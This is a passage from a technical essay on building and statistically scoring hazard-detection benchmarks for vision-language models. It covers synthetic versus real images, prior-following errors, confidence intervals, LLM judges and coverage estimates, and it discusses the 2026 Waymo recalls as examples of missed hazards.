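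An older image generator can lower scores much more than a newer one. *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), a test of cultural knowledge, compares real images of 100 facts with synthetic images of the same facts from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and its predecessor. On average, models scored 1.7% lower on the newer generator's images than on the real ones, but over 21.3% lower on the older generator's. Llama 3.2 Vision, for example, scored 78% on the real images, 76% on the newer synthetic ones and 55% on the older ones.

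Scores on two editors' images can also match because the editors make the same mistakes. If both tend to draw deer standing side-on in the middle of the lane, the scores will match but won't measure how well the tested model handles a deer facing the camera at the edge of the trees.

### Comparing with real photographs

Researchers in road anomaly detection faced this problem before VLMs were common. Their software marks the parts of a street image that show something it wasn't trained to recognize. The Fishyscapes benchmark (2019) pasted unusual objects into street photographs, which made exact labels easy to produce, and also included photographs of real obstacles. SegmentMeIfYouCan (2021) used only real images, some from the web and some that the researchers took of obstacles on roads. Builders of hazard tests can combine the two approaches by making a large synthetic set and checking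 it against a small real one.

The real photographs should show the same hazards as the synthetic images, at a similar size and visibility, and be paired with the same questions. People tend to photograph what they have noticed, so a casual collection will contain too many large, obvious hazards, and models will do better on it for that reason alone.

The comparison should cover the ranking of the models as well as their average scores. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) argues that a synthetic benchmark doesn't have to reproduce the scores on real data, but must at least put the models in the same order. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. For *n* models without ties, where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, it equals

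1 − 6 × (the sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1)).

It is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

In *RealityBench*, the most detailed recent comparison, Perrault and colleagues tested 22 models on rendered frames and real photographs with three questions: what a tape measure reads, which side of a car is shown, and how severe the damage to a car is. The rank correlations between the two sets ranged from 0.63 to 0.79 and were lowest for severity. The photographs matched the rendered frames only approximately, since they showed tape measures against laptops and fences instead of solar panels.

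These correlations are high enough to tell strong models from weak ones, but not to rank models of similar ability, such as two leading ones. With 22 models, a correlation of 0.63 means that a model's two ranks typically differ by about five places, and 0.79 by about four. The models also ranged from small ones that can run on a phone to the largest commercial ones, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

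The severity result matters because hazard tests often include severity judgments. It is based on only 63 real photographs and one person's ratings, so the lower correlation may partly reflect noise in the labels.

*Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026) compares models on 50 synthetic and 50 real street scenes. All the models had lower agreement scores on the synthetic scenes, but their ranking stayed the same. A synthetic set with this pattern can still be used to rank models, but its average scores shouldn't be reported as real-world performance.

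*Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards* (2026) summarises a study in which Neece and Fascetti tested three models on construction site hazards, using both real pictures and images from a game engine. The 95% intervals of the scores overlapped substantially. That is encouraging, but overlapping intervals don't show that two scores are equal. With 50 pictures of each kind, scores of 60% and 75% would have intervals of about 46% to 74% and 63% to 87%, which overlap despite a gap of 15 points. Reporting the difference between the two scores with its own interval is more informative.

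Whether models do better or worse on synthetic pictures than on real ones helps to find the cause of the difference. If they do worse, the builder should look for badly drawn hazards and for pictures that don't show what the answer key lists. If they do better, artifacts may be revealing the hazards, or the generator may have drawn the hazards larger and clearer than real ones. Inserting harmless objects can help distinguish these two explanations, because artifacts should also cause alarms when the inserted object is safe.

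## Scoring the answers and deciding how many scenes are needed

Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 hazardous scenes right. In the other 40, the first model reports a clear road. The second reports an obstacle in 35 of them but gets its type wrong, for example by calling a pallet a ladder. Both models are 60% accurate, but the first would leave a driver without a warning in 40 scenes and the second in five.

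### Separating the usual answer from other errors

PriVE-Bench, the test that Sun and colleagues published in July 2026, records this difference by sorting answers into correct, prior-following and other, where "other" covers answers that are vague, contradictory or off the point. The scores are

accuracy = correct answers / all scored answers,

prior-following error rate = prior-following answers / all scored answers,

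other rate = other answers / all scored answers.

The three rates add up to 100%. Server errors and empty replies don't count as answers, so the researchers report them separately.

The benchmark has 1,469 altered images in five areas: missing parts, wrong counts, changed fashion logos, changed everyday objects and manipulated brain scans. The table gives the averages over these areas for five of the eight models tested.

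| Model | Originals: correct | Altered: correct | Altered: prior-following | Altered: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% | 51.3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 83.7% | 40.3% | 58.8% | 0.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.8% | 27.5% | 68.6% | 3.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.2% | 30.5% | 61.1% | 8.4% |

The averages hide large differences between areas. GPT-5 was right on 15.1% of the altered counting images but on 85.1% of the altered everyday objects, higher than its 72.6% on the originals. A hazard test should likewise report rates separately for each kind of hazard.

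Some of the gap between prior-following and other errors comes from the question format. On a yes/no question, almost any wrong answer is the one that would be right for the usual scene, so labeling errors as prior-following adds nothing to the accuracy score. The four-option questions of Alzahrani and colleagues are more informative, because random wrong guesses would match the usual count a third of the time. On altered images, 77% of the models' errors matched it.

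PriVE-Bench's prompts also state the usual fact before asking the question, so the results come from a stress test rather than ordinary use. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) presents ten selected cases in which rewording a text changed a model's answer even though the picture and the meaning stayed the same.

The scores of Alzahrani and colleagues are a better guide for newer models and for questions that don't state the prior. The open model Gemma-4-31B was right on 64.6% of their altered images, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 47.5%. Models gave the usual count for 64% to 67% of the images with parts removed, but for only 22% to 36% of those with parts added. If this carries over to hazards, models will overlook a missing guardrail more often than an extra object, so the two should have separate scores.

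Sun and colleagues also tested whether a closer view helps. A crop of the altered detail raised GPT-5's accuracy by 4.5 points, and adding an enlarged view to the full picture raised Claude Sonnet 4's by 11.8. Both views lowered accuracy for five of the six open models. With InternVL3.5-38B, the crop reduced prior-following errors by 2.8 points but increased other errors by 8.5, so accuracy fell by 5.7. Scoring only prior-following errors would have made this look like an improvement. The researchers placed the crops around the known location of the change, so a camera system that has to find the hazard itself would probably gain less.

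Dividing "other" further is useful in a hazard test, because a driver can act on "something is in the lane, but I can't tell what" but not on a remark about the weather. A model that gives good descriptions won't necessarily admit uncertainty. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026), a test with scientific figures, GPT-5.2 ranked first for the quality of its descriptions but fourth for admitting uncertainty when asked directly.

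For the pallet item, the builder took the usual answers from the model's replies when it was not shown the pictures. *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence* (2026) similarly uses the answer that a model ranks highest from the text alone. That answer can differ from the one a builder would label as usual. If the question alone leads a model to answer "hazard", the errors it makes by following that prior are false alarms on safe scenes.

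### Asking the same question eight times

A model that reports a clear road in a scene with a deer may have failed to detect the deer, or may have detected it and still given the usual answer. Repeating the question can help distinguish these cases, because VLMs usually sample their words partly at random, so the answers vary.

Ling, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes*, sampled eight answers per question from three open models. They used the unusual pictures from *CDH-Bench* (2026), which has 300 matched pairs of ordinary and altered images, and asked multiple-choice questions. Two measures summarise the answers. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct, and prior-lock@*k* is the chance that all *k* give the usual answer. If *c* of *n* sampled answers are correct and *p* give the usual answer, then for that question

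pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

prior-lock@*k* = C(*p*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. For example, if one of eight answers is correct and six give the usual answer, pass@2 is 1 − 21/28 = 25% and prior-lock@2 is 15/28, or about 54%.

Sampling eight answers instead of one raised pass@*k* by 15 to 22 points and lowered prior-lock@*k* by 14 to 18. In one picture, a chair floats in mid-air. About seven in eight answers put it on the floor, and some described its legs as resting on the rug. The rest correctly reported that the legs touched nothing. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models detect the evidence but usually follow the prior when they answer.

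The rise in pass@*k* is weak evidence for this, because more attempts also mean more lucky guesses. A model with a 5% chance of picking the right option by luck has a 34% chance of doing so at least once in eight attempts. A builder can check for luck by asking the same question eight times about the matched safe scene. If the model mentions a deer about as often in the safe scene, its occasional correct answers on the hazardous scene don't show that it detected the deer.

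A second experiment supports the conclusion better. Ling and colleagues trained the language part of Qwen3-VL-8B on written descriptions of unusual scenes, using no pictures and leaving the image encoder unchanged. The model's average accuracy on three sets of unusual pictures rose from 66.8% to 80.4%, and its scores on ordinary pictures changed by no more than 0.3 points. The encoder must already have supplied enough information to answer many of the questions the model used to get wrong. It may not do so for very small objects, such as a deer eight pixels wide.

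None of this helps a dashboard assistant that gives one answer, since a driver who hears "the road is clear" can't know that another attempt would have mentioned the deer. A majority vote would make things worse for the floating chair, where the usual answer outnumbers the other seven to one. The system could instead warn the driver if any of eight answers mentions a hazard, but this would also produce more false alarms. If each answer independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%.

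The headline score should therefore be the average accuracy of single answers. Pass@8 is useful for finding out why a model fails, but reporting it as the detection rate will overrate the system.

### How much a score can vary by chance

If a model detects the hazard in 90 of 100 independent scenes, another 100 scenes of the same kind could easily give 85 or 94. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the underlying rate:

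(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed share, *n* the number of scenes and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 90 out of 100, it runs from 82.6% to 94.5%. The simpler formula *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) fails near 0% and 100%. After 100 correct answers out of 100 it gives an interval of zero width, as if the model could never fail.

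If a model's true failure rate is *f*, the chance that it makes no mistakes in *n* independent scenes is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*, so 300 scenes without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and the builder would need about 470 scenes to support the same 1% bound. These bounds apply only to scenes like those in the set. They don't bound the failure rate in use if the scenes come from a search with unknown weights.

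Repeating each question reduces the variation that comes from the model's random choice of words. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. Averaging four answers to each question halves the variance of the score, but even unlimited repetition removes only two thirds of it. The rest comes from the choice of questions, and only more questions can reduce it. Miller also advises against turning down the randomness setting to steady the scores, because that can change the model's behaviour. The sensible setting for a hazard test is the one used in the product.

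### Why edits of one photograph count for less

These formulas assume independent scenes. If a model misreads a dark country road, it may miss the deer, the pallet and the cyclist that an editor has added to it, so the three errors are partly one error. For *m* images per source image and a correlation *r* between their scores, the effective number of images is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*).

MovSafeBench has 7,254 edited images from 400 photographs, or about 18.1 per photograph. If the correlation is 0.3, they carry as much information as

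7,254 / (1 + 17.1 × 0.3) ≈ 1,180

independent images. For a score of about 40%, the 95% interval widens from about ±1.1 points to ±2.8. The 0.3 is an assumption. With a correlation of 0.1 the effective number would be about 2,670, and with 0.6 about 640.

Adding more edits of the same photographs soon stops helping. If scores on edits of the same photograph have a correlation of 0.3, even an unlimited number of edits of 400 photographs would give only as much information as 400 / 0.3 ≈ 1,333 independent images. A builder with money for 1,000 more items should spend it on new source images first.

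Once the results are in, the analyst can use clustered standard errors to account for the correlation instead of guessing it. For each source image, the analyst subtracts the overall average from the score of each edit and adds up the differences. The analyst then squares these totals, sums the squares, takes the square root, and divides by the number of items to get the standard error. Miller used this method on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and got a standard error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 when he treated the questions as independent.

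Another method is to draw source images at random with replacement, take all the edits of each, recompute the score, and repeat several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions with their paraphrases in this way, and cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library that handles both clustering and paired comparisons.

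### Comparing hazardous and safe scenes in pairs

A model's two answers to a matched pair can combine in four ways. Suppose a model produces these results on 200 pairs:

| Hazardous scene | Safe scene | Pairs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | No warning | 120 | The model responds to the hazard |
| Warning | Warning | 50 | It warns about anything similar |
| No warning | No warning | 26 | It misses the hazard |
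| No warning | Warning | 4 | Chance or confusion |

The model detects 85% of the hazards and gives false alarms on 27% of the safe scenes, but gets both scenes right in only 60% of the pairs. The first two figures don't determine the third, which could have been anywhere from 58% to 73%.

*CDH-Bench* treats success on the ordinary picture and failure on the altered one as a sign that the model's prior has overridden the image. The 26 pairs with no warning in the table fit this pattern. The inference holds only if people can see the hazard, because a deer too faint for anyone to make out would produce the same result.

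Testing models on the same pairs also makes comparisons between them more precise. Suppose model A gets 210 of 300 pairs right and model B gets 189, a difference of 7 points. If each had answered a different set of pairs, the 95% interval would run from about −0.5 to 14.5 points, so B could be as good as A. If they had answered the same pairs, with only A right on 33 and only B right on 12, the interval would run from 2.7 to 11.3 points. It is narrower because the models were both right or both wrong on the other 255 pairs, so those pairs add no noise to the difference.

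For planning, Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference between two models. For right-or-wrong answers to the same items, it comes to roughly

7.85 × (share of items on which only one model is right) / (difference)²,

which gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Miller's own example needs 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 points, but it assumes scores without any randomness in the answers. With one right-or-wrong answer to each question, Miller's other assumptions lead to about 3,900.

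| Aim | Independent scenes or pairs |
|---|---|
| Show a miss rate below 1%, with no misses | 300 |
| Show the same with one miss | 470 |
| Measure a detection rate of about 90% to within 3 points | 380 |
| Detect a 7-point difference between models that disagree on 15% of pairs | 240 |
| Detect a 3-point difference between the same models | 1,310 |

These numbers apply to each claim separately, so a builder who wants to show a miss rate below 1% for each of deer, pallets and cyclists needs 300 scenes of each.

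### From test scores to warnings in use

A hazard test usually contains about as many hazardous scenes as safe ones, and a road doesn't. Suppose a model detects 90% of hazards and gives false alarms on 5% of safe scenes. If one scene in 3,000 is hazardous, three million scenes contain 1,000 hazards, and the model warns of 900 of them. It also gives 149,950 false alarms on the other 2,999,000 scenes. The share of warnings that are true is

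900 / (900 + 149,950) ≈ 0.6%.

A system that checked one scene a second would give about 180 false alarms an hour. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.03% for half the warnings to be true. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that the rate is that low requires testing about 10,000 independent safe scenes without a false alarm. Testing for false alarms may therefore require far more scenes than testing detection.

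Those 10,000 scenes should come from ordinary recordings. Matched safe scenes contain lookalikes chosen to be difficult, so their false alarm rate will probably be higher than in real use, and using it here would make the system look worse than it is. A real product can also combine several frames before warning, so the builder should measure false alarms for the whole system as well as for single pictures.

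### Weighting by severity

Missing a toddler should count for more than missing a pothole, and severity weights are one way to score this. The weighted miss rate is the total weight of the missed hazards divided by the total weight of all the hazards. If a test has 100 minor, 60 serious and 40 fatal hazards, with weights of 1, 10 and 100 respectively, the total weight of all the hazards is 4,700.

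| | Minor missed | Serious missed | Fatal missed | Unweighted miss rate | Weighted miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 6 | 2 | 19% | 6.2% |
| Model B | 5 | 3 | 8 | 8% | 17.8% |

B looks better without weights, but these weights put A ahead. If the weights are 1, 2 and 4 instead, B is ahead again, at 11.3% to A's 13.2%. The builder should set the weights before seeing any results, explain them, and publish the miss rate for each level of severity so that readers can apply their own weights.

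Weighting also makes the score less precise, because a few scenes now decide most of it. The effective number of scenes is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. In this example, it is

4,700² / (100 × 1² + 60 × 10² + 40 × 100²) ≈ 54

instead of 200. A test that will weight fatal hazards heavily needs to include many of them, even if they are rare in use.

### Using a model to grade the answers

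A program can score multiple-choice answers, but someone has to read free descriptions, and builders often give this job to a second language model, called a judge. Judges make mistakes in both directions. Let *a* be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and *b* the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the true accuracy is *t*, the judge will on average report

*t* × *a* + (1 − *t*) × (1 − *b*).

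Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.7. It would report 60% for a model that is right half the time and 84% for one that is right 90% of the time, so a gap of 40 points shrinks to 24. Solving for *t* gives the correction

*t* = (reported accuracy + *b* − 1) / (*a* + *b* − 1).

Estimating *a* and *b* requires people to grade a sample of the same answers. When this judge's grades give an accuracy of 30%, about 200 human-graded answers, half of them correct, narrow the 95% interval to just under 10 percentage points.

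The sample should include answers from every model in the comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured judges by *a* + *b* − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect grading. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on a Qwen model's answers but 0.09 on a Gemma model's. Applying one model's correction to another can reverse which appears better. In PriVE-Bench, GPT-4o-mini graded the commercial models' yes/no and open-ended answers, while Qwen3-8B graded those of the open models, so some of the difference between the two groups may come from the judges.

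A judge model that is given the picture may have the same priors as the model under test. When Lei and colleagues used a Qwen model to score generated images, it sometimes gave high marks to pictures that showed the ordinary version instead of the unusual one requested, and they had to give it stricter instructions. The judge in PriVE-Bench compares the answer with descriptions of the correct answer and the usual one, without the picture. This keeps the judge's visual priors out of the grading, but it also means the judge can't recognize a real hazard that is missing from the answer key.

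People should grade the doubtful cases. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a judge model that retrieves more information when its confidence is low and passes the answer to a person if that doesn't help. If the question is only whether a model's failure rate exceeds a set limit, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) offers a statistical test that combines a small set of human grades with a large set from a judge model. In a hazard test, people should also read a random sample of the answers that the judge accepted, because it may mark a missed hazard as correct, for example by accepting "there may be wildlife in the area" when a deer is in the lane.

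## Estimating which hazards the set leaves out

Even a precise score doesn't show how a model handles kinds of hazard that the builder left out, such as a mattress sliding off a roof rack. The builder can't list hazards that nobody has thought of, but can use how often new kinds turn up to estimate how much is missing.

### Coverage needs a stated population

Coverage is the share of the hazards that occur in use that the test set represents. *SCOUT* (2025), which presents a method for checking driving datasets, defines it relative to all possible conditions, behaviours and hazards in the operational design domain. No one can count all possible hazards, so a builder who wants to report a percentage has to choose a population that someone has recorded or can sample, such as accidental poisonings of children under five that US emergency departments treated in 2025.

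The percentage covered also depends on whether we count types of accident, individual accidents or deaths. Suppose the population contains ten types of accident and the test set includes eight of them, so it covers 80% of the types. If those eight types account for 99% of accidents but only half of deaths, the set covers 99% of accidents and 50% of deaths.

Counting single conditions can hide missing combinations. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for judging tests in world-model simulators, therefore combines two figures:

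coverage = *α* × (weighted average coverage of single dimensions) + (1 − *α*) × (coverage of pairs),

where *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that the tester chooses. For example, a set might include all four road types and all five hazards on a list, but only 8 of the 20 pairs. Its single coverage is 100%, its pair coverage is 40%, and with *α* = 0.5 the result is 70%. This is still a percentage of the builder's own list, so a hazard that isn't on the list can't lower it.

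Representativeness, unlike coverage, compares how often each condition occurs in the test set and in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes earlier work that takes the frequencies in use from maps, weather services, traffic counters and accident databases. Its own method treats the true frequencies as unknown and estimates them. A hazard set is unrepresentative on purpose, but the comparison can still reveal a condition, such as rain at night, that is common in use and missing from the set.

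### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 deals with harm that a road vehicle causes although nothing in it has broken, for example because its software misreads a scene. As *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains, the standard classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. "Hazardous" here means that the scenario makes the system behave dangerously, so the same pallet can be hazardous for one model and not for another. For a dashboard assistant, the four areas might look like this:

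| | Not hazardous for this system | Hazardous for this system |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a pallet at noon, which it reports | Area 2: a pallet at dusk, which it often misses |
| Unknown | Area 4: an unlisted hazard that it would report anyway | Area 3: an unlisted hazard that it would miss |

The aim is to make area 3 as small as possible. In the process described in *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), developers first identify hazards and decide how much risk is acceptable, then look for weaknesses in the system and the conditions that trigger them. They test the known unsafe scenarios (area 2) and search for unknown ones (area 3). If the remaining risk is too high, they change the system. Discovering a new hazard moves it from area 3 to area 2, and fixing the model moves it to area 1.

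*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, which also depends on how often they occur and how much harm they do. The standard calls for explicit evaluation of known scenarios and statistical testing of unknown ones. A hazard test set can help evaluate the known scenarios, but it can't do the statistical testing because its scenes are not a random sample of use.

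### Where each method is blind

Every method of building a test set starts from a list, a log or a generator. A list contains only what its authors know, and a covering array built from it can't add a condition they left out. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) makes the same criticism of methods that describe traffic with predefined tags.

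Scenes from logs are mostly ones that a person or program flagged. Simulators mostly produce scenes that someone modelled, and image generators mostly produce scenes that someone asked for. An adversarial search can change only the settings its designers gave it, and it tends to find the same few failures repeatedly.

Combining methods helps if they miss different hazards. But a list drafted by a language model and a set of web photographs may both leave out a hazard that people rarely write about or photograph.

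### Good–Turing: how often will a new type appear?

Suppose a builder collects 500 reports of household accidents and sorts them into 120 types, 45 of which occur only once. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies this kind of estimate to machine learning, traces the method to a 1953 paper by Good. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next report will be of a new type is

types seen once / number of reports = 45 / 500 = 9%.

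If we remove one of the 500 reports at random, the chance that its type is absent from the other 499 is exactly 9%, because 45 of the reports are the only ones of their type. The chance that the next report to arrive will be of a new type is about the same.

The estimate has a random error. If *f*₁ types occur once and *f*₂ occur twice among *n* reports, its standard error is roughly

√(*f*₁ + 2*f*₂ − *f*₁²/*n*) / *n*.

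With 20 types seen twice, this is 1.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 5.5% to 12.5%.

The 9% is a share of future reports. Chao's 1984 formula gives an estimated lower bound on the number of missing types of *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) = 45²/40, or about 51. A test set with all 120 known types would cover about 91% of future reports but at most about 70% of the types.

One report of a hazard type may not be enough to write good test items. *Blind-Spot Mass* extends the estimate to types reported fewer than some minimum number of times. If the builder wants at least two reports of each type, the estimated share of future reports that involve types with fewer than two so far is about (45 + 2 × 20)/500 = 17%.

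The related coupon collector's problem calculates how many reports are needed to see every hazard type. With 120 equally common types, about 930 reports give a 95% chance of seeing them all. But a type that makes up one report in 10,000 needs about 30,000 reports for the same chance of appearing at least once, and the builder has to assume that frequency without having seen the type.

### Capture–recapture: what did both teams miss?

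Two teams can also list hazards separately and compare their results. Suppose they inspect the same homes, one finds 80 hazards, the other finds 60, and 40 appear on both lists. The first team found 40 of the second team's 60, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the hazards, the total is

80 × 60 / 40 = 120.

Together the teams found 80 + 60 − 40 = 100 hazards out of an estimated total of 120, so both missed about 20. Biologists use the same method to estimate fish populations by marking some fish, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. With numbers this small, chance alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 105 to 134 for the total.

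The calculation assumes that a hazard found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second team. In practice, some hazards are easier for everyone to find. Suppose the homes contain 200 hazards, 120 conspicuous and 80 of a kind that neither team was trained to look for. The teams could produce exactly the same lists, and the estimate would still be 120. It would leave out all 80 unknown unknowns, the kinds of hazard that nobody thought of or observed. Two teams of engineers from the same company will probably have this problem, and so will two language models trained on similar text.

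Teams that specialise in different things cause the opposite error. If one team looks mostly at kitchens and the other mostly at bathrooms, few hazards will appear on both lists and the estimated total will be too high.

### What counts as one type, and when the estimates stop applying

Both estimates depend on how finely the builder divides hazards into types. If the builder sorts the 500 household reports into 12 broad groups, such as burns and falls, every group will probably contain several reports, so the Good–Turing estimate will be 0%. If the builder instead describes each report along all six dimensions of the hazard list, perhaps 400 descriptions will occur only once, and the estimate will be 80%.

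Capture–recapture estimates can also be too high if the two teams word the same hazard differently and the builder doesn't match the entries. One team may write "pills within reach" and the other "open medicine cupboard". If the builder overlooks 10 of the 40 matches this way, the estimated total rises from 120 to 160, and the estimated number of hazards that both teams missed rises from 20 to 50.

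Yu and colleagues merged hazards that call for the same remedy. This rule is a reasonable start, but it may be too coarse for a model. A pill case in full view and one half hidden by a newspaper call for the same remedy, but a model could easily recognize the first and miss the second. Builders should choose their rule before counting and also publish the estimates for a coarser and a finer division.

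The Good–Turing estimate also holds only for further reports drawn in the same way. Reports from Phoenix in summer give little information about hazards in snow. Waymo was operating in 15 US cities by November 2026 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) links the expansion to a series of situations the cars were not prepared for.

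Reports that arrive in groups can also make the estimate too low. If five cars enter the same closed road on the same day, that hazard type has five reports and is left out of the count of types seen once. The builder should count such a group as one event.

### What failed in the Waymo recalls

Two recalls in the spring of 2026 involved hazards that would be on almost any list. The reports Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, show where a test could have gone wrong. They can't show how a VLM would have described the scenes, because they cover the whole driving system.

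The first, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covers 3,791 vehicles. On April 20, an empty Waymo reached an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected the water, slowed and drove on. The same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive if flooding was likely. When Waymo filed the report in May, it was still developing a final remedy.

The second, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers 3,871 vehicles and 13 events on three days. On April 11 and 19, cars in Phoenix failed to recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how the cars detected and responded to closures. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo said the system had wrongly prioritized avoiding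 other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. It decided on the recall on June 8 and had updated all its driverless vehicles by June 29.

The problem came back, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven more closed-lane events between October 1 and November 9, which led to a recall of 4,488 vehicles. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these events.

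Waymo's list already included flooding. The rules that Xu and colleagues wrote to search Waymo's logs for WOD-E2E, published in 2025, covered flooded roads. Work zones were also a known problem. Besides the Xiaomi crash, Song and colleagues list one from August 2025 in which a Baidu robotaxi in Chongqing drove through temporary barriers into a construction pit.

The flood was at least a failure of response, since the car had detected the water. The Phoenix events were failures of recognition, and the Bay Area events may have been either or both. It is harder to tell whether Waymo's tests also had gaps, because the recall reports don't describe the tests the system had passed. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a column on the recalls, makes a similar distinction between recognition and setting priorities. It argues that situations covered in training can combine with speed, traffic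 and temporary signs to produce new failures.

Two other recalls fit that description. In one, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo crashed after following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The other, in late 2025, was over cars passing stopped school buses, for which Waymo knew of 12 citations. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes the remedy as new software that stopped the system from prioritizing keeping out of other vehicles' way. NHTSA reopened the matter in November 2026 because most of the violations had happened after the fix.

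A test set could have one item on floods and another on fast roads and still miss the combination in the first recall. The next table gives illustrative items for the combinations, which do not come from the recall reports themselves.

| Event | What went wrong | Item that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded road | The car slowed but didn't stop | Deep water on a 40 mph road, with a question about what to do |
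| Closed ramps in Phoenix | The car didn't recognize the signs | A closed ramp, paired with the same ramp open |
| Closed lanes in the Bay Area | Wrong priority, missed construction zone, or both | Cones ahead and a truck drifting into the car's lane, with separate questions about the scene and the action |
| Officer directing traffic | The officer was out of view for a moment | A video in which a van passes in front of the officer |

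"Is the road flooded?" would be the wrong question for the first item, since a system with the same fault could answer it correctly. The last item needs video because a photograph can't show both the signal and the moment when the officer disappears.

The return of the closed-lane problem is also a reason to write more than one item per incident. The DoNews column recommends rebuilding each failure with other speeds, cone layouts and nearby vehicles, then checking that the fix hasn't made the system too cautious elsewhere. This widens coverage around a hazard that has already occurred, but it won't reveal unrelated hazards.

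### Sifakis's objection and the developers' reply

肖 (2026), in *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*, interviewed Joseph Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award, about how robotaxi companies argue that their cars are safe. One US company cites 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident, a figure Sifakis considers technically meaningless. For it to be meaningful, he says, the company would have to tie the simulated miles to real driving and state the weather, the roads and the vehicle's configuration.

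Sifakis argues that engineers need a coverage criterion, a way to show that their tests have covered every possible dangerous situation. He holds that conventional software has a mature theory of coverage and autonomous driving has none, so there is no scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe. He counts about 15 kinds of manoeuvre that a car performs. Engineers can verify each one separately, but they also have to verify the combinations, which is harder. Fifteen manoeuvres give 225 ordered pairs and 3,375 sequences of three, even before accounting for differences in weather and traffic.

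Sifakis also advises Cao Cao Mobility, a Chinese ride-hailing company that is developing robotaxis, and he prefers China's approach of setting rules and testing compliance to the US reliance on companies' own statistics. That is a reason to read the comparison between the countries carefully, but it doesn't weaken the point about mileage, which is that ten billion simulated miles without a flooded road provide no evidence about flooded roads.

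The developers' best answer is their record on real roads. Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Rivers) and better performance than comparable human benchmarks (Claims Journal). This kind of evidence doesn't require a list of hazards, because a crash counts even if nobody had thought of the hazard that caused it.

Even a good crash record covers only the roads, weather and software of the period when the cars drove those miles. It is also imprecise for the worst outcomes, since showing that fatal crashes happen less than once in 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles without one. The eleven closed-lane events in the autumn wouldn't appear in it because nobody crashed, so a fleet can have fewer crashes than human drivers and still repeatedly drive into places where people are working.

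Developers can also identify the conditions that trigger failures, fix the failures one by one and keep monitoring the cars in service, as ISO 21448 recommends. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) accepts that this could in principle replace some of the billions of test miles, but warns that it may not be affordable if there are very many rare triggers. If there are 1,000 triggers and each occurs once in 10 million miles, the fleet meets one every 10,000 miles on average. Fixing 100 of them raises that to only about 11,100 miles.

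Sifakis is right that simulated mileage needs a coverage criterion, but having one wouldn't be enough either. Tests can execute every line of a program and still miss a bug. Similarly, a test set can fill every cell in a table of hazards while the model fails on something the table doesn't distinguish. The practical course for a builder is to report coverage of a stated list, an estimate of what the list leaves out, and any record from real use, without presenting one as a substitute for another.

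### Finding more of what is missing

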